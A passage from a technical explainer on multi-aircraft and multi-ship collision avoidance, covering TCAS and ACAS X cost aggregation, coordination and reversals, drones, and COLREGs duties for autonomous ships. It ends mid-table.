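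The simulation left out several things that matter in real traffic. Only one aircraft carried TCAS. The other two had transponders, which made them visible to it, but they received no advisories. The pilot always responded in the standard way, with a five-second delay for the first advisory. Billingsley and colleagues also didn't count near collisions between the other two aircraft, since the TCAS doesn't control either of them.

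### Should a system add up the risks or look at the worst one?

For each intruder, ACAS X looks up the cost of each possible advisory. It then combines the costs across intruders and picks the advisory with the lowest combined cost. Asmar and Kochenderfer compared adding the costs up with taking the highest, and illustrated the difference with invented costs for two intruders.

| | No alert | Climb | Descend |
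|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for intruder 1 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Cost for intruder 2 | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Maximum | 15 | 11 | 8 |

If the system adds the costs for the two intruders, it chooses to climb, with a total of 11. Climbing is ideal for avoiding intruder 2 but risky with intruder 1. If the system instead compares the highest cost of each manoeuvre, it chooses to descend, because the highest cost is 8 for descending and 11 for climbing. Descending isn't the best way to avoid intruder 2, but it avoids a very high cost for either intruder.

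Adding up the costs also counts some penalties twice. The small penalty for alerting the pilot, 0.0025, becomes 0.005 with two intruders, although the pilot hears only one alert. This can delay the alert just when the pilot needs more warning. Taking the maximum avoids the double counting.

Whether the system adds the costs calculated for each intruder or takes the maximum, it cannot alert earlier than it would for one of the intruders alone. If "no alert" has the lowest cost for each intruder separately, it also has the lowest combined cost. But an aircraft caught between two others may need to start climbing or descending early to get above or below both. Asmar and Kochenderfer found these "sandwich" encounters particularly hard to resolve.

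A distant aircraft that poses no danger could also distort the combined costs. ACAS X therefore includes an intruder's costs only if that intruder would trigger an alert on its own. This prevents needless interference, but it means that ACAS X, like TCAS, can overlook an aircraft that isn't yet a threat when it first chooses a direction. In the earlier example, the cost of climbing towards the aircraft flying level 1,000 feet above could be high, but ACAS X would initially leave it out.

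An aircraft that levels off between two intruders can also come too close to both. In one simulated encounter, the intruders were 170 feet apart in altitude, so an aircraft exactly halfway between them would be 85 feet from each, inside the 100-foot limit for a near mid-air collision. Asmar and Kochenderfer therefore stopped ACAS X from advising a level-off within a set vertical distance (150 feet in this example) of an intruder without a collision-avoidance system. In a test of 500,000 encounters, each with two such intruders, this rule cut the risk ratio from 0.072 to 0.041.

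They then compared ACAS X with TCAS in larger sets of simulated three-aircraft encounters. The results below are for the version of ACAS X that takes the maximum of the costs. The version that adds them up gave nearly the same risk ratios.

| Aircraft carrying a system | Risk ratio, TCAS | Risk ratio, ACAS X | Induced per million encounters, TCAS | Induced per million encounters, ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
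| One of three | 0.130 | 0.104 | 202 | 143 |
| Two of three | 0.117 | 0.106 | 217 | 311 |
| All three | 0.084 | 0.072 | 65 | 44 |

ACAS X had a lower risk ratio than TCAS in all three cases, but it induced 43% more near collisions when two aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system and the third did not. In many of these near collisions, ACAS X responded to the other equipped aircraft with a manoeuvre towards the unequipped one. It often advised the pilot to level off, which would have worked if the third aircraft had also received an advisory and moved away.

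In this mixed case, ACAS X still had about 180 fewer near collisions in total per million encounters than TCAS, so the risk ratio alone would not show the increase in induced near collisions.

### The domino effect

The simulated pilots in these studies followed their advisories accurately, but real pilots sometimes climb or descend too far, which can bring them close to aircraft that weren't part of the original encounter. Specialists call it a domino effect when one of those aircraft then receives an advisory of its own.

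This became a particular concern in Europe in January 2002, when the standard vertical separation between aircraft at roughly 29,000 to 41,000 feet fell from 2,000 to 1,000 feet. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II operations in European RVSM airspace* (2006), a safety bulletin for pilots and controllers, describes several real encounters under the new rules. (EUROCONTROL is the European air traffic management organisation.)

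In one encounter, a controller cleared an MD80 to descend from 34,000 feet without noticing a Boeing 737 at 33,000 feet. TCAS instructed the MD80 to climb and the 737 to descend, and they passed 1,400 feet apart vertically. In a simulation without these manoeuvres, the separation was only 100 feet. However, the 737 pilot kept descending after TCAS weakened the advisory, and even after it announced that the conflict was over. The aircraft descended 1,000 feet instead of the 300 that an accurate response would have required, which would have put it in the path of any aircraft cruising one level below.

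In another encounter, an Airbus A320 was flying at 38,000 feet, with a Boeing 767 crossing 1,000 feet below and an A319 crossing 1,000 feet above. The controller mistakenly cleared the A320 to descend. TCAS issued a climb advisory, which the pilot followed, but the pilot then ignored a weakened advisory and kept climbing towards the A319, creating a second conflict. TCAS next issued an advisory to level off between the other two aircraft, and the pilot complied, which stopped the conflict from spreading. The A320 passed about 700 feet from the A319, whose crew received a traffic alert but no instruction to manoeuvre.

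A full domino effect occurred when another A320's transponder reported false changes in altitude. The A320 was flying level at 36,000 feet, safely separated from a 737 at 35,000 feet and a Boeing 757 at 34,000. When the A320's reported altitude jumped by 100 feet, the 737's TCAS wrongly calculated that the A320 was descending at 3,300 feet per minute. A change of 100 feet in two seconds would be 3,000 feet per minute. The TCAS told the 737 pilot to descend, and as the aircraft approached the 757, TCAS told the 757 pilot to descend as well. The 737 pilot levelled off and passed 1,000 feet above the 757.

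Raynaud and Arino (2006), in *Final report on the safety of ACAS II*, analyse what appears to be the same event. They found that although the faulty transponder's false altitude reports started the sequence, a standard response by the pilots would have prevented the domino effect on the third aircraft.

Raynaud and Arino also simulated stronger responses. In one case, a pilot climbed so aggressively that the aircraft had to keep climbing through the altitude of the one above, which descended to pass below it. They conclude that prompt and accurate responses are unlikely to set off a domino effect unless the first two aircraft meet at the same altitude. Those aircraft have to climb or descend further to get the required separation, so even a correct response takes them closer to the next level.

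A response that is too strong can also injure people on board, even if no other aircraft comes near. EUROCONTROL describes a pilot who descended far too fast after an advisory and then pulled out of the descent sharply. The acceleration changed from −1.06 g to +2.48 g in four seconds and injured 21 people, four seriously.

### How serious is the problem?

Encounters between three or more aircraft are rare in European high-altitude airspace. Raynaud and Arino estimate one every 500,000 flight hours. Their radar recordings contained nine, and they found no safety problem in how TCAS handled them. To study more dangerous cases, they simulated sets of 100,000 close encounters between three aircraft, with 90% of pilots responding to their advisories.

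The risk ratio averaged about 6% across the three-aircraft sets, so TCAS reduced the risk of collision by a factor of about 15, compared with a risk ratio of 1.7% in two-aircraft encounters in the same airspace. In all but one of the three-aircraft sets, the induced risk was two to three times the unresolved risk. Billingsley and colleagues found a similar reversal in their American simulations, where unresolved near collisions outnumbered induced ones with one intruder, but induced ones were the majority with two. When a third aircraft is nearby, most of the remaining risk therefore seems to come from manoeuvres that TCAS has triggered.

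Billingsley and colleagues found no contradictory advisories in their simulations, but Raynaud and Arino found that TCAS could produce an unexpected "Climb, Descend" instruction and sometimes issued its level-off instruction too late. Raynaud and Arino considered these faults tolerable because they affect only a small share of an already rare type of encounter, but recommended further work to correct them.

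TCAS version 7.1, now compulsory in Europe, replaces the instruction "Adjust vertical speed" with "Level off". The older instruction was the weakened advisory that the pilots ignored in the encounters with the MD80 and the first A320. *TCAS II version 7.1* reports many other cases in which pilots responded to it by climbing or descending faster instead of more slowly.

In simulations by Billingsley and colleagues, version 7.1 lowered the risk ratio only from 13.33% to 13.27%. But the simulated pilots never misunderstood the old instruction, so this figure doesn't include the benefit of clearer wording. Levelling off sooner also keeps the aircraft closer to its own altitude, which should help traffic at the levels above and below.

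### Denser traffic and drones

Three-aircraft encounters will become more common as traffic grows. If aircraft were scattered at random, doubling their number in the same airspace would produce four times as many encounters between two aircraft and eight times as many between three. Air traffic control keeps real traffic much more orderly, so this is only a rough guide. Engineers designed TCAS for up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 within a radius of 5 nautical miles. Tang and colleagues expect drones to raise traffic density in some small areas for short periods.

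ACAS X now has versions for airliners (ACAS Xa), large drones (Xu), small drones (sXu), and helicopters and urban air taxis (Xr), according to *ACAS X*, a web page from MGHPCC, a computing centre in Massachusetts. Asmar and Kochenderfer's results come from a 2013 research version, so they can't establish how safely the current versions deal with a third aircraft.

The simulations that mixed equipped and unequipped aircraft are still a useful warning about drones. Two airliners with ACAS X could avoid each other but move towards a drone that has no collision-avoidance system, as happened with the unequipped aircraft. The versions of ACAS X that can advise turns offer another option when there is traffic both above and below, but a turn keeps the aircraft at its present altitude, where it may meet other traffic.

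The simulations also assumed that the third aircraft had a working transponder. TCAS can't detect a drone without one, so it could tell an airliner's pilots to climb straight towards the drone without warning them of it.

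## What happens when both aircraft take avoiding action?

If the intruder also carries a collision-avoidance system, both pilots may receive advisories at almost the same moment. An advisory that would work well for one aircraft alone can then be useless, because the other aircraft is manoeuvring too.

### When both aircraft climb

Suppose two aircraft, A and B, are flying level at 15,000 feet, 25 seconds from a head-on collision. A pilot who takes 5 seconds to respond and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute moves 500 feet in the remaining 20 seconds, ignoring the time needed to reach that rate. The vertical distance at the closest point of approach depends on both pilots:

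| | B stays level | B climbs | B descends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A climbs | 500 ft | 0 ft | 1,000 ft |
| A descends | 500 ft | 1,000 ft | 0 ft |

If only one aircraft manoeuvres, climbing and descending work equally well. If both climb 500 feet, they still collide, but if one climbs and the other descends, they get twice the separation that either could achieve alone.

Two identical systems could in principle choose compatible manoeuvres without communicating, if both worked out the same pair from the same data. Asmar (2013), in *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, tested this idea with ACAS X in 1.3 million simulated encounters. One aircraft chose its advisory as usual, while the other looked up the best advisory for the first aircraft and did the opposite. With perfect data, this cut the risk ratio from 0.056 to 0.009. With realistic sensor errors, the risk ratio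 fell only from 0.055 to 0.035, because the two systems' estimates of the encounter differed. When the aircraft exchanged messages, the risk ratio was 0.0025 despite the errors.

### The message and the tie-break

ACAS X uses the same messages as TCAS. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) describes how the two aircraft exchange them. Before selecting a direction, each system checks whether it has received a message from the other aircraft. If it hasn't, it selects the direction that best suits the encounter. If aircraft A's system selects a climb, it sends aircraft B a message, known as a complement, meaning "do not climb". When B's system identifies A as a threat, it can select only a downward advisory, but it still sets the strength of that advisory.

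A's system repeats the message at least once a second while its advisory lasts and, according to Asmar and Kochenderfer, sends a cancellation at the end. Under the southern African *SADC Aviation Safety Organization Regulations*, a complement lapses after six seconds unless a new one arrives. If necessary, the transponder sends each message 6 to 12 times within a tenth of a second. Asmar and Kochenderfer knew of no coordination failure in TCAS operation.

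EUROCONTROL warns that the word "coordination" may mislead, since the two systems don't negotiate and each only transmits its intended manoeuvre to the other. Each pair of aircraft coordinates separately, so an aircraft between two others can send the higher one an instruction not to descend and the lower one an instruction not to climb.

Usually one system detects the threat slightly earlier, and its choice of manoeuvre prevails. Often only one pilot receives an advisory. Both pilots received an advisory in only 170 of the 1,072 encounters that radars recorded in the busiest European airspace.

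If both systems choose at the same moment, they may choose the same direction. Each transponder has its own 24-bit address, and the aircraft with the higher address must yield. In an example from Asmar, both systems choose a climb 18 seconds into the encounter. One second later, the yielding aircraft receives the message "do not climb". Its system assigns an infinite penalty to every upward advisory, and the remaining option with the lowest penalty is to descend at 1,500 feet per minute.

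The yielding pilot therefore hears an instruction to climb, followed almost immediately by one to descend. A pilot who needs five seconds to respond won't have started climbing yet, so the first instruction has little effect on the aircraft's height. According to Chludzinski (2009), in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 Using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator*, TCAS used to delay the display by three seconds in such cases, but version 7 removed the delay.

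Using the address lets both systems apply the rule instantly and get the same answer, although the address is unrelated to which aircraft is better placed to climb.

### Reversals that made things worse

In the simplest form of the rule, the priority aircraft's choice of direction prevails even if it chooses second. In one encounter that Asmar and Kochenderfer simulated, the yielding aircraft issued its advisory two seconds before the priority aircraft chose the same direction, so the yielding aircraft had to reverse. The priority aircraft then reversed too, which forced the yielding aircraft to reverse again, and they passed 15 feet apart vertically. When the priority aircraft had to respect the earlier advisory, as TCAS already required, they passed 340 feet apart.

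Reversals can also go wrong when the first two advisories are compatible. ACAS X scores possible advisories as if the intruder had no collision-avoidance system, so the scores don't account for the intruder's pilot responding to an advisory. In another simulated encounter, the priority aircraft received an instruction at 26 seconds to descend. The yielding aircraft, which had been descending, received one to climb. Its pilot couldn't begin to respond until about 31 seconds, and the aircraft visibly levelled off at about 33.

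At 32 seconds, the priority aircraft's system still estimated that the intruder was descending quickly, so it reversed its advisory to a climb. It later changed the advisory back to a descent. The two aircraft passed 35 feet apart vertically, a near mid-air collision, although both simulated pilots had followed their instructions.

Asmar and Kochenderfer's remedy bars the priority aircraft from reversing or cancelling its advisory for ten seconds after it receives a conflicting message, if the intruder is within 200 feet vertically. The priority aircraft may still strengthen its advisory. In this encounter, the advisory at 32 seconds became a faster descent instead of a climb, and the separation was 385 feet.

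The intruder needs about ten seconds to change from a descent to a climb at 1,500 feet per minute. After the five-second delay, the change itself takes about six seconds at the quarter-g acceleration that the simulation assumes.

### How much does coordination help?

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested these rules in half a million encounters between two aircraft with ACAS X, running each encounter twice so that each aircraft had priority once. They ran the same encounters with TCAS.

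| Coordination rules | Risk ratio | Induced near collisions per million encounters | Unresolved near collisions per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0492 | 86 | 58 |
| Advisories must be compatible | 0.0107 | 20 | 12 |
| The priority aircraft's first advisory must also be compatible | 0.00591 | 13 | 4 |
| All refinements, including the bar on reversals | 0.00326 | 6 | 3 |
| TCAS | 0.00881 | 18 | 8 |

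Even without coordination, ACAS X cut near collisions by about 95%, presumably because the aircraft's positions usually lead the two systems to choose opposite directions. Making the advisories compatible removed 78% of the remaining near collisions, and each of the next two steps removed about 45% of those still left. The full version also stops the yielding aircraft from ending its advisory when it should reverse it.

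With all the refinements, ACAS X had a risk ratio 63% lower than that of TCAS and issued advisories in 28% of encounters, compared with 53% for TCAS. The comparison with TCAS is less certain than the benefit of coordination. In Asmar's larger set of encounters, with slightly different refinements, the risk ratio was only 27% lower (0.00185 for ACAS X and 0.00254 for TCAS). ACAS X also induced almost twice as many near collisions as TCAS in that set, but about a third as many in the half-million encounters.

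### When a reversal is needed

Barring reversals helps only if the other pilot follows the advisory. If that pilot ignores it, the priority aircraft may need to reverse but have to wait before doing so. Designers have been especially concerned about pilots ignoring advisories since the mid-air collision at Überlingen in 2002.

Asmar and Kochenderfer measured this drawback. When the yielding pilot never responded, the risk ratio was 0.0289 with the bar and 0.0249 without it, an exception to their statement that the full version did best in every scenario. When both pilots responded normally, the bar lowered the risk ratio from 0.00591 to 0.00326. By these figures, the bar reduces overall risk unless more than about 40% of yielding pilots ignore their advisories. When the yielding pilot responded two seconds late, the bar also lowered the risk ratio, from 0.0135 to 0.00795.

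Up to version 6.04a, TCAS could not reverse an advisory against another TCAS aircraft once the two had coordinated, because its designers assumed that pilots would comply. Some pilots didn't, so version 7 allowed reversals. Chludzinski reports that in early tests of version 7, encounters with a reversal lost vertical separation more often than they gained it. A revision improved the results.

European monitoring, which began in 2000, then found encounters in which version 7 failed to reverse its advisory when it should have. In a "vertical chase", for example, the priority aircraft's pilot ignores an instruction to climb and keeps descending, while the other pilot correctly follows an instruction to descend. Both aircraft then descend together, and the address rule can prevent the other aircraft's system from reversing its advisory. Version 7.1 can detect that its own pilot isn't complying.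 The priority aircraft's system can then change its advisory to a descent, which changes the other aircraft's to a climb.

Chludzinski compared versions 7 and 7.1 of TCAS using about 8.4 million simulated encounters. When both aircraft had TCAS but one pilot ignored the advisory, version 7.1 prevented 648 near collisions that version 7 had not, and produced 40 new ones. When both pilots complied, version 7.1 prevented no additional near collisions and produced 23 new ones.

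In most of those 23, TCAS had instructed an aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 feet per minute to go the other way. The aircraft took so long to level off that TCAS treated the encounter as a vertical chase and reversed its instruction unnecessarily. The 35-foot encounter went wrong for much the same reason. For the first few seconds, a tracker can't distinguish a slow response from no response, so a rule that allows earlier reversals will also produce more unnecessary ones.

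The Federal Aviation Administration timed the manoeuvres in its simulation to be as difficult as possible for TCAS, so Chludzinski's counts don't show how often such failures happen in service. Reversals of any kind are rare. EUROCONTROL reports five in about 9 million flight hours, during which pilots received 1,242 initial advisories. The current rules limit the priority aircraft to one reversal per intruder in each encounter, apart from any tie-break.

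The system can also include the intruder's likely response in its calculation, a simple form of interaction-aware prediction. Asmar recalculated the costs for ACAS X, assuming that the intruder would follow its own advisories. Between two equipped aircraft, the risk ratio fell only from 0.00185 to 0.00173. Against aircraft without a collision-avoidance system, it rose by 8% or 25%, depending on the type of transponder. It also rose by about 10% when an equipped intruder's pilot ignored the advisory. Asmar concluded that the simpler coordination rules suited ACAS X better.

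### Airliners with different systems

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, introduced ACAS Xa into the international standards in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022). Because the European Union rule lets an airliner carry either ACAS Xa or TCAS version 7.1, aircraft with different systems will meet. Both systems use the same messages and tie-break, so their advisories should be compatible, but the systems alert at different times and issue advisories of different strengths.

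The two sets of simulations from 2013 give different answers about how well the research version of ACAS X worked with TCAS:

| Priority aircraft | Yielding aircraft | Risk ratio, Asmar and Kochenderfer | Risk ratio, Asmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | ACAS X | 0.00326 | 0.00185 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 0.00290 | 0.00209 |
| ACAS X | TCAS | 0.00371 | 0.00259 |
| TCAS | TCAS | 0.00881 | 0.00254 |

In the first set, replacing TCAS with ACAS X on either aircraft cut the risk by more than half. In the second, the replacement cut the risk by 18% if the ACAS X aircraft had to yield and made almost no difference if that aircraft had priority. The mixed pairs in the second set induced two to three times as many near collisions as two TCAS aircraft, although they left fewer near collisions unresolved. Neither set suggests that mixing the systems makes flying much more dangerous, but the large safety gain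 in the first set may not be typical.

### Airliners and uncrewed aircraft

When a drone turns to avoid an airliner, the turn can affect the drone's altitude and so interfere with the airliner's climb or descent. Londner (2015), in *Interoperability of Horizontal and Vertical Resolution Advisories*, gives the example of a drone climbing slowly near its maximum altitude while an airliner descends towards it. TCAS directs the airliner's pilot to keep descending and pass below the drone. At about the same time, the drone's system directs it to turn. The drone can't turn and climb at once in such thin air, so it starts to descend as well.

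Londner simulated several million encounters under deliberately bad conditions. The drone never turned, and when first instructed to turn, it changed its vertical speed towards the airliner's intended path. For comparison, against an ordinary aircraft with a transponder but no collision-avoidance system, the risk ratio was 0.030 if the airliner carried TCAS and 0.014 if it carried ACAS Xa. Changes in the drone's vertical speed of 500 feet per minute or less added no risk for TCAS. Larger changes increased the risk, more so for TCAS than for ACAS Xa.

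Londner then tested one-way coordination, in which the drone had to stop climbing whenever the airliner's pilot received an advisory to climb, and stop descending whenever the advisory was to descend. The risk ratio fell below the comparison figures for every combination of vertical speeds tested. Because this arrangement doesn't restrict the airliner's choice of manoeuvre, it needs no rule for deciding which aircraft's choice takes priority.

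The current standards go further for large drones. They include the *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020) from RTCA, the American body that sets standards for aviation equipment. EUROCONTROL explains that ACAS Xu sends each aircraft it identifies as a threat a message with separate vertical and horizontal parts. An airliner with TCAS or ACAS Xa coordinates only through the vertical part, so the drone can turn freely, but any climb or descent must be compatible with the airliner's manoeuvre.

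ACAS Xu normally respects an advisory that the other aircraft has already issued. The exception is when the yielding aircraft chose less than three seconds earlier to cross the priority aircraft's altitude. The priority aircraft may then make it reverse and stay on its own side. At that point the yielding aircraft will usually have barely begun to move.

ACAS sXu, the collision-avoidance system for small drones (typically under 25 kg), doesn't coordinate with TCAS or ACAS Xa. These drones carry no transponder, so they have to do all the avoiding. The airliner won't cancel out the drone's manoeuvre by responding to it, but it may still climb or descend to avoid a third aircraft, and the drone will receive no coordination message to warn it. Small drones could coordinate with one another over a direct radio link, but this link was not yet available in April 2025.

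Neither ACAS Xu nor ACAS sXu had approval to operate in European airspace at that date. Manufacturers have also developed their own collision-avoidance systems for drones, which don't necessarily follow the ACAS Xu standard. EUROCONTROL warns that these systems' manoeuvres may not be compatible with those of TCAS and ACAS X, and standards bodies are still working on the problem.

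## Do the rules of the sea tell an autonomous ship what other vessels will do?

Two airliners can avoid each other because their systems exchange messages that rule out incompatible manoeuvres. Ships have no such exchange, so each crew uses the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) to work out what the other ship should do. This works well when two ships meet and both crews follow the rules, but with three ships the rules can give one captain contradictory duties.

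### Who gives way and who holds course

Porathe, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* (2019), traces the rules back to 1840. In that year Trinity House, the London lighthouse authority, required steamships on crossing courses to turn to starboard (right) and pass on each other's port (left) side. The present version dates from 1972. For two power-driven vessels in sight of each other, it sets out three kinds of encounter:

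| Encounter | Who must give way | What the other vessel must do |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Both, by turning right | |
| Crossing | The vessel that has the other on its right | Hold course and speed |
| Overtaking | The overtaking vessel, on either side | Hold course and speed |

Sailors call the two roles the give-way vessel and the stand-on vessel. Unlike a driver on the road, the stand-on vessel's crew has a legal duty to keep the same course and speed, which is what a straight-line forecast assumes. This makes the give-way crew's forecast much easier.

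The stand-on crew also needs to predict what the give-way vessel will do, so the give-way vessel's action must be "early and substantial" and large enough for others to notice by eye or on radar. A ship travelling at 5 metres per second (about 10 knots) that turns by 5 degrees moves only 26 m sideways in the first minute, which another crew could easily miss. A 30-degree turn moves it 150 m in the same time.

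*Autonomous Collision Avoidance at Sea* (Burmeister and Constapel, 2021) divides an encounter into four stages with different duties. Before there is a risk of collision, both vessels are free to manoeuvre. Once there is a risk, the give-way vessel must keep clear and the stand-on vessel must hold course. If the give-way vessel clearly isn't acting, the stand-on vessel may manoeuvre. Once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone, the stand-on vessel must manoeuvre.

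The rules don't specify how many minutes or miles separate these stages. A late give-way vessel may start its turn just as the stand-on crew loses patience and acts, so that both ships manoeuvre at once. One rule reduces this danger by directing the stand-on vessel not to turn left, if possible, for a vessel on its left. That turn would take it towards a ship that is probably turning right to pass behind it.

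### A ship on each side

Suppose the own ship and two others, A and B, are all sailing at 5 metres per second. The own ship is heading north. Ship A is 3,000 m to the east and 3,000 m to the north of it, heading west, and will collide with it in 10 minutes. Ship B is 5,000 m to the west and 5,000 m to the north of the own ship, heading east, and will collide with it in about 17 minutes. A and B will pass 2,000 m apart, so they are no danger to each other.

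The own ship must give way to A, on its right, and hold its course and speed for B, on its left, but it can't do both.

Suppose the own ship turns east for five minutes to let A pass, then turns north again. It passes about 2,100 m from A. While heading east, it sails parallel to B and their relative positions don't change, so the two ships are still on a collision course when it turns north again. B's crew saw the own ship turn away and may believe it was keeping clear of them, when it was avoiding A.

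The own ship could also slow to half speed. This works if B holds its course, but B's crew may already have done what the rules require and turned right, say by 30 degrees, to pass behind the own ship. They would have chosen that course expecting the own ship to keep its speed.

| What the own ship does | Closest distance to A | Closest distance to B, if B holds its course | Closest distance to B, if B has turned right by 30 degrees |
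|---|---|---|---|
| Holds course and speed | 0 m | 0 m | 1,830 m |
| Turns east for five minutes, then north again | 2,121 m | 0 m, after about 22 minutes | 2,379 m |
| Slows to half speed | 1,342 m | 2,236 m | 506 m |

Turning is the better choice if B gives way, and slowing is better if it doesn't. (The figures are for ships that turn or slow down instantly and don't manoeuvre again.) All three crews have plenty of time to correct a mistake here, but they would have less time and room in a busy strait.

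### Why the rules give no single answer

The COLREGs allow a crew to depart from them "to avoid immediate danger", so avoiding a collision comes before everything else. But they don't specify which duty to break when two conflict, as Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*. Many programs rank giving way above holding course, which would settle the own ship's choice between its duties. The programmers chose that order, though, and B's crew has no way of knowing it.

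Lercher and colleagues counted the possible lawful outcomes of a three-ship encounter in which each ship must give way to one of the others and hold course for the third. Each ship has 41 possible paths, which makes 68,921 combinations. In 102 of these, no ship could comply better with the rules by changing only its own path.

Three captains could therefore each choose a path from some lawful combination and still end up with incompatible paths. The drivers of the two cars heading for one gap face the same problem.

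More information about the ships reduces the number of possible combinations. When the researchers assumed that each ship was also meant to reach its destination by a short, fast route, 17 combinations remained. When one ship also prioritised giving way over holding course, 11 remained, and when another did the opposite, 6 remained. But a crew normally can't tell what another ship's owner or programmer prefers.

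### What software finds hard

Even with two ships, a program must turn the rules' general words into numbers. *Safety of autonomous shipping* (Porathe, 2019) notes that the rules give no distance or time for "early" and no angle for "substantial". The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, suggests keeping other ships 2 nautical miles away in the open sea and 1 in restricted waters. By that guideline, the own ship's turn in the example is wide enough in restricted waters but not in the open sea, because it clears A by 1.1 nautical miles.

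Some programmers use fuzzy logic, which rates the safety of a passing distance from 0 to 1 instead of classing it as safe or unsafe. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes this approach, but reports that it is still a major challenge to check that software applies the rules reliably. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) also lists translating the rules into algorithms as unfinished work.

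Sharp limits also cause problems. In *Staying on Spec* (2026), the software treats an encounter as head-on if the other vessel approaches within 10 degrees of the bow on either side. Both ships must turn if the other vessel is 9 degrees to the right, but at 11 degrees the encounter is a crossing and only one must turn. A sensor error of 2 degrees can therefore change the program's prediction of what the other ship will do.

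When fog prevents two vessels from seeing each other, neither has the right of way and both must keep clear. Porathe points out that whether this rule applies depends on what a human eye could see, so even an automated ship with excellent radar has to judge the visibility. Fog also comes in banks, so a ship in clear air may be meeting one that is hidden. Of the 48 publications on collision avoidance that Burmeister and Constapel reviewed, only three took visibility into account.

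The rules also require good seamanship, meaning the precautions that experienced sailors would take, but do not list those precautions. *Challenges and Solutions to COLREGs on MASS Ethical Issues* (He, Shanghai Maritime University, 2024) gives the example of an officer on watch who monitors vessels that pose no danger at the moment, because one of them may turn to avoid another ship and so come towards the officer's own. A program that follows only the ships already on a collision course would notice this late, as with the aircraft systems that leave out an intruder until it becomes a threat.

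An officer on a fast ferry between Sweden and Denmark told Porathe that the crew always kept out of everybody's way because the ferry was so fast and manoeuvrable. Crews on the ferries between Helsingborg and Helsingør have a similar habit. A program that relies only on the COLREGs will sometimes predict that such a ferry will hold its course when it is about to turn. Porathe suggests learning local habits from the position reports that ships broadcast through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a transponder that large ships must carry.

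Small boats often don't carry AIS, and wooden fishing boats also give weak radar echoes. According to He's paper, many small-boat crews don't know the rules or ignore them, and their boats may stop, speed up or turn without warning. Officers on larger ships often can't tell whether a small boat is fishing, although this can change who has to give way.

When a small boat forces a large ship to depart from the rules, the ship's officers also need to contact other large ships nearby. Suppose the crews of two ships meeting head-on agree by radio to pass on each other's right side. An automated ship that can't interpret the conversation will predict that both will turn right, and may plan a course through water that one of them is about to enter.

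Experienced navigators don't all make the same choice in an emergency. In one study, 31 people, mostly ships' officers, received a questionnaire about a large ship in a narrow channel with a small boat in its way. One answer from the tanker masters was that a fully loaded supertanker would ram the boat in extreme circumstances, because running aground could spill its oil. Almost all the junior officers preferred to run aground. The sample is small and the question hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a forecast of what a ship will do in such an emergency would have to depend on the type of ship and who is in command.

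### Should automated ships behave like human navigators?

Porathe argues that automated ships should follow the COLREGs and manoeuvre as a human would, even where software could calculate something cleverer. People will continue to command many of the ships at sea, and they need to understand what an automated ship is doing. A computer that tracks traffic over a long distance could foresee a close encounter well before a human navigator would and turn to prevent it, but the turn might make no sense to an officer on a nearby ship.

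Porathe also wants automated ships to be easier for other crews to understand. They could show a purple light at night and the letter "A" beside their symbol on other ships' charts. They could publish a live chart of the vessels their sensors have detected, so that a fishing crew could check whether their boat was on it. They could also broadcast their intended route. In 2014, 11 officers, harbour masters, pilots and traffic controllers tried route sharing in a simulator, and their comments were positive overall. The trial collected opinions, so it doesn't show whether sharing routes prevents collisions.

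In *Hybrid Navigation Acceptability and Safety* (2024), Clement, Dubromel and colleagues argue against strict rule-following. They say human navigators sometimes break the rules to avoid danger, and programs that treat the rules as fixed limits ignore what those navigators intend. They propose software that learns from records of past voyages how people interpret the rules in practice. They also warn that someone who knows exactly how an automated ship will respond could force it off its route. The paper sets out a research plan and reports no results.

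The triangle study gives this warning some support. In one test, Lercher and colleagues had a ship ignore the rules and sail straight for its destination at full speed. Because it happened to be the stand-on vessel towards both other ships, its behaviour was lawful and they had to go round it. A ship can therefore get its preferred outcome from law-abiding neighbours without breaking any rule.

Murray and Perera (2021), in *Proactive Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Ships*, suggest using past traffic to predict encounters so early that there is no risk of collision yet and ships have more flexibility because the COLREGs' duties don't apply. A small course change is then enough. For example, a 2-degree turn moves a ship 0.7 nautical miles from its original path after 20 nautical miles. They think experienced navigators already do something like this.

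These are the early manoeuvres that Porathe fears other crews won't understand. A 2-degree turn is also hard to notice, so it gives other crews little sign of what the ship will do next. But a ship that waits until there is a risk of collision and then makes a large, lawful turn may disturb more of the traffic around it.

Porathe's argument is strongest when two ships meet, because the rules give a clear answer and an unusual manoeuvre would only cause confusion. It is weaker with three ships, because a ship could take several different paths while following every rule. The other crews can't predict its path from the rules alone, so they need to know which one it has chosen.

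Sharing routes would help with both problems, since an early turn is much less puzzling if other crews can see the new route on their charts. Porathe also describes "moving havens", a method that submarines use. Each vessel has a box that moves along its planned route, and vessels that stay in their boxes keep clear of one another. But fishing boats and pleasure craft wouldn't be part of such a system, so their crews would still have to judge an automated ship by its movements.

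### How planners cope with several vessels

For a long time, researchers mostly avoided the multi-ship problem. Of the 48 publications from 2015 to 2020 in Burmeister and Constapel's review, 14 tested their methods only on encounters with a single vessel, and only two used more than ten. About half didn't make clear how many vessels their methods could handle. Most of the tests took place in simulators the researchers had built themselves.

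In *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways*, Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) simulated small autonomous boats on maps of Amsterdam's canals. Their planner tries a thousand or more sequences of thruster commands for its own boat and the boats nearby, and favours those that work well for all of them. It penalises collisions and breaches of two rules based on the COLREGs: turn right when meeting head-on, and give way to a boat from the right. They compared this planner with a version that assumed the other boats would hold their course and speed.

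In each of three places, four boats had to get past one another 20 times with each version:

| How each boat's path is planned | Runs | Collisions | Deadlocks | Rule violations |
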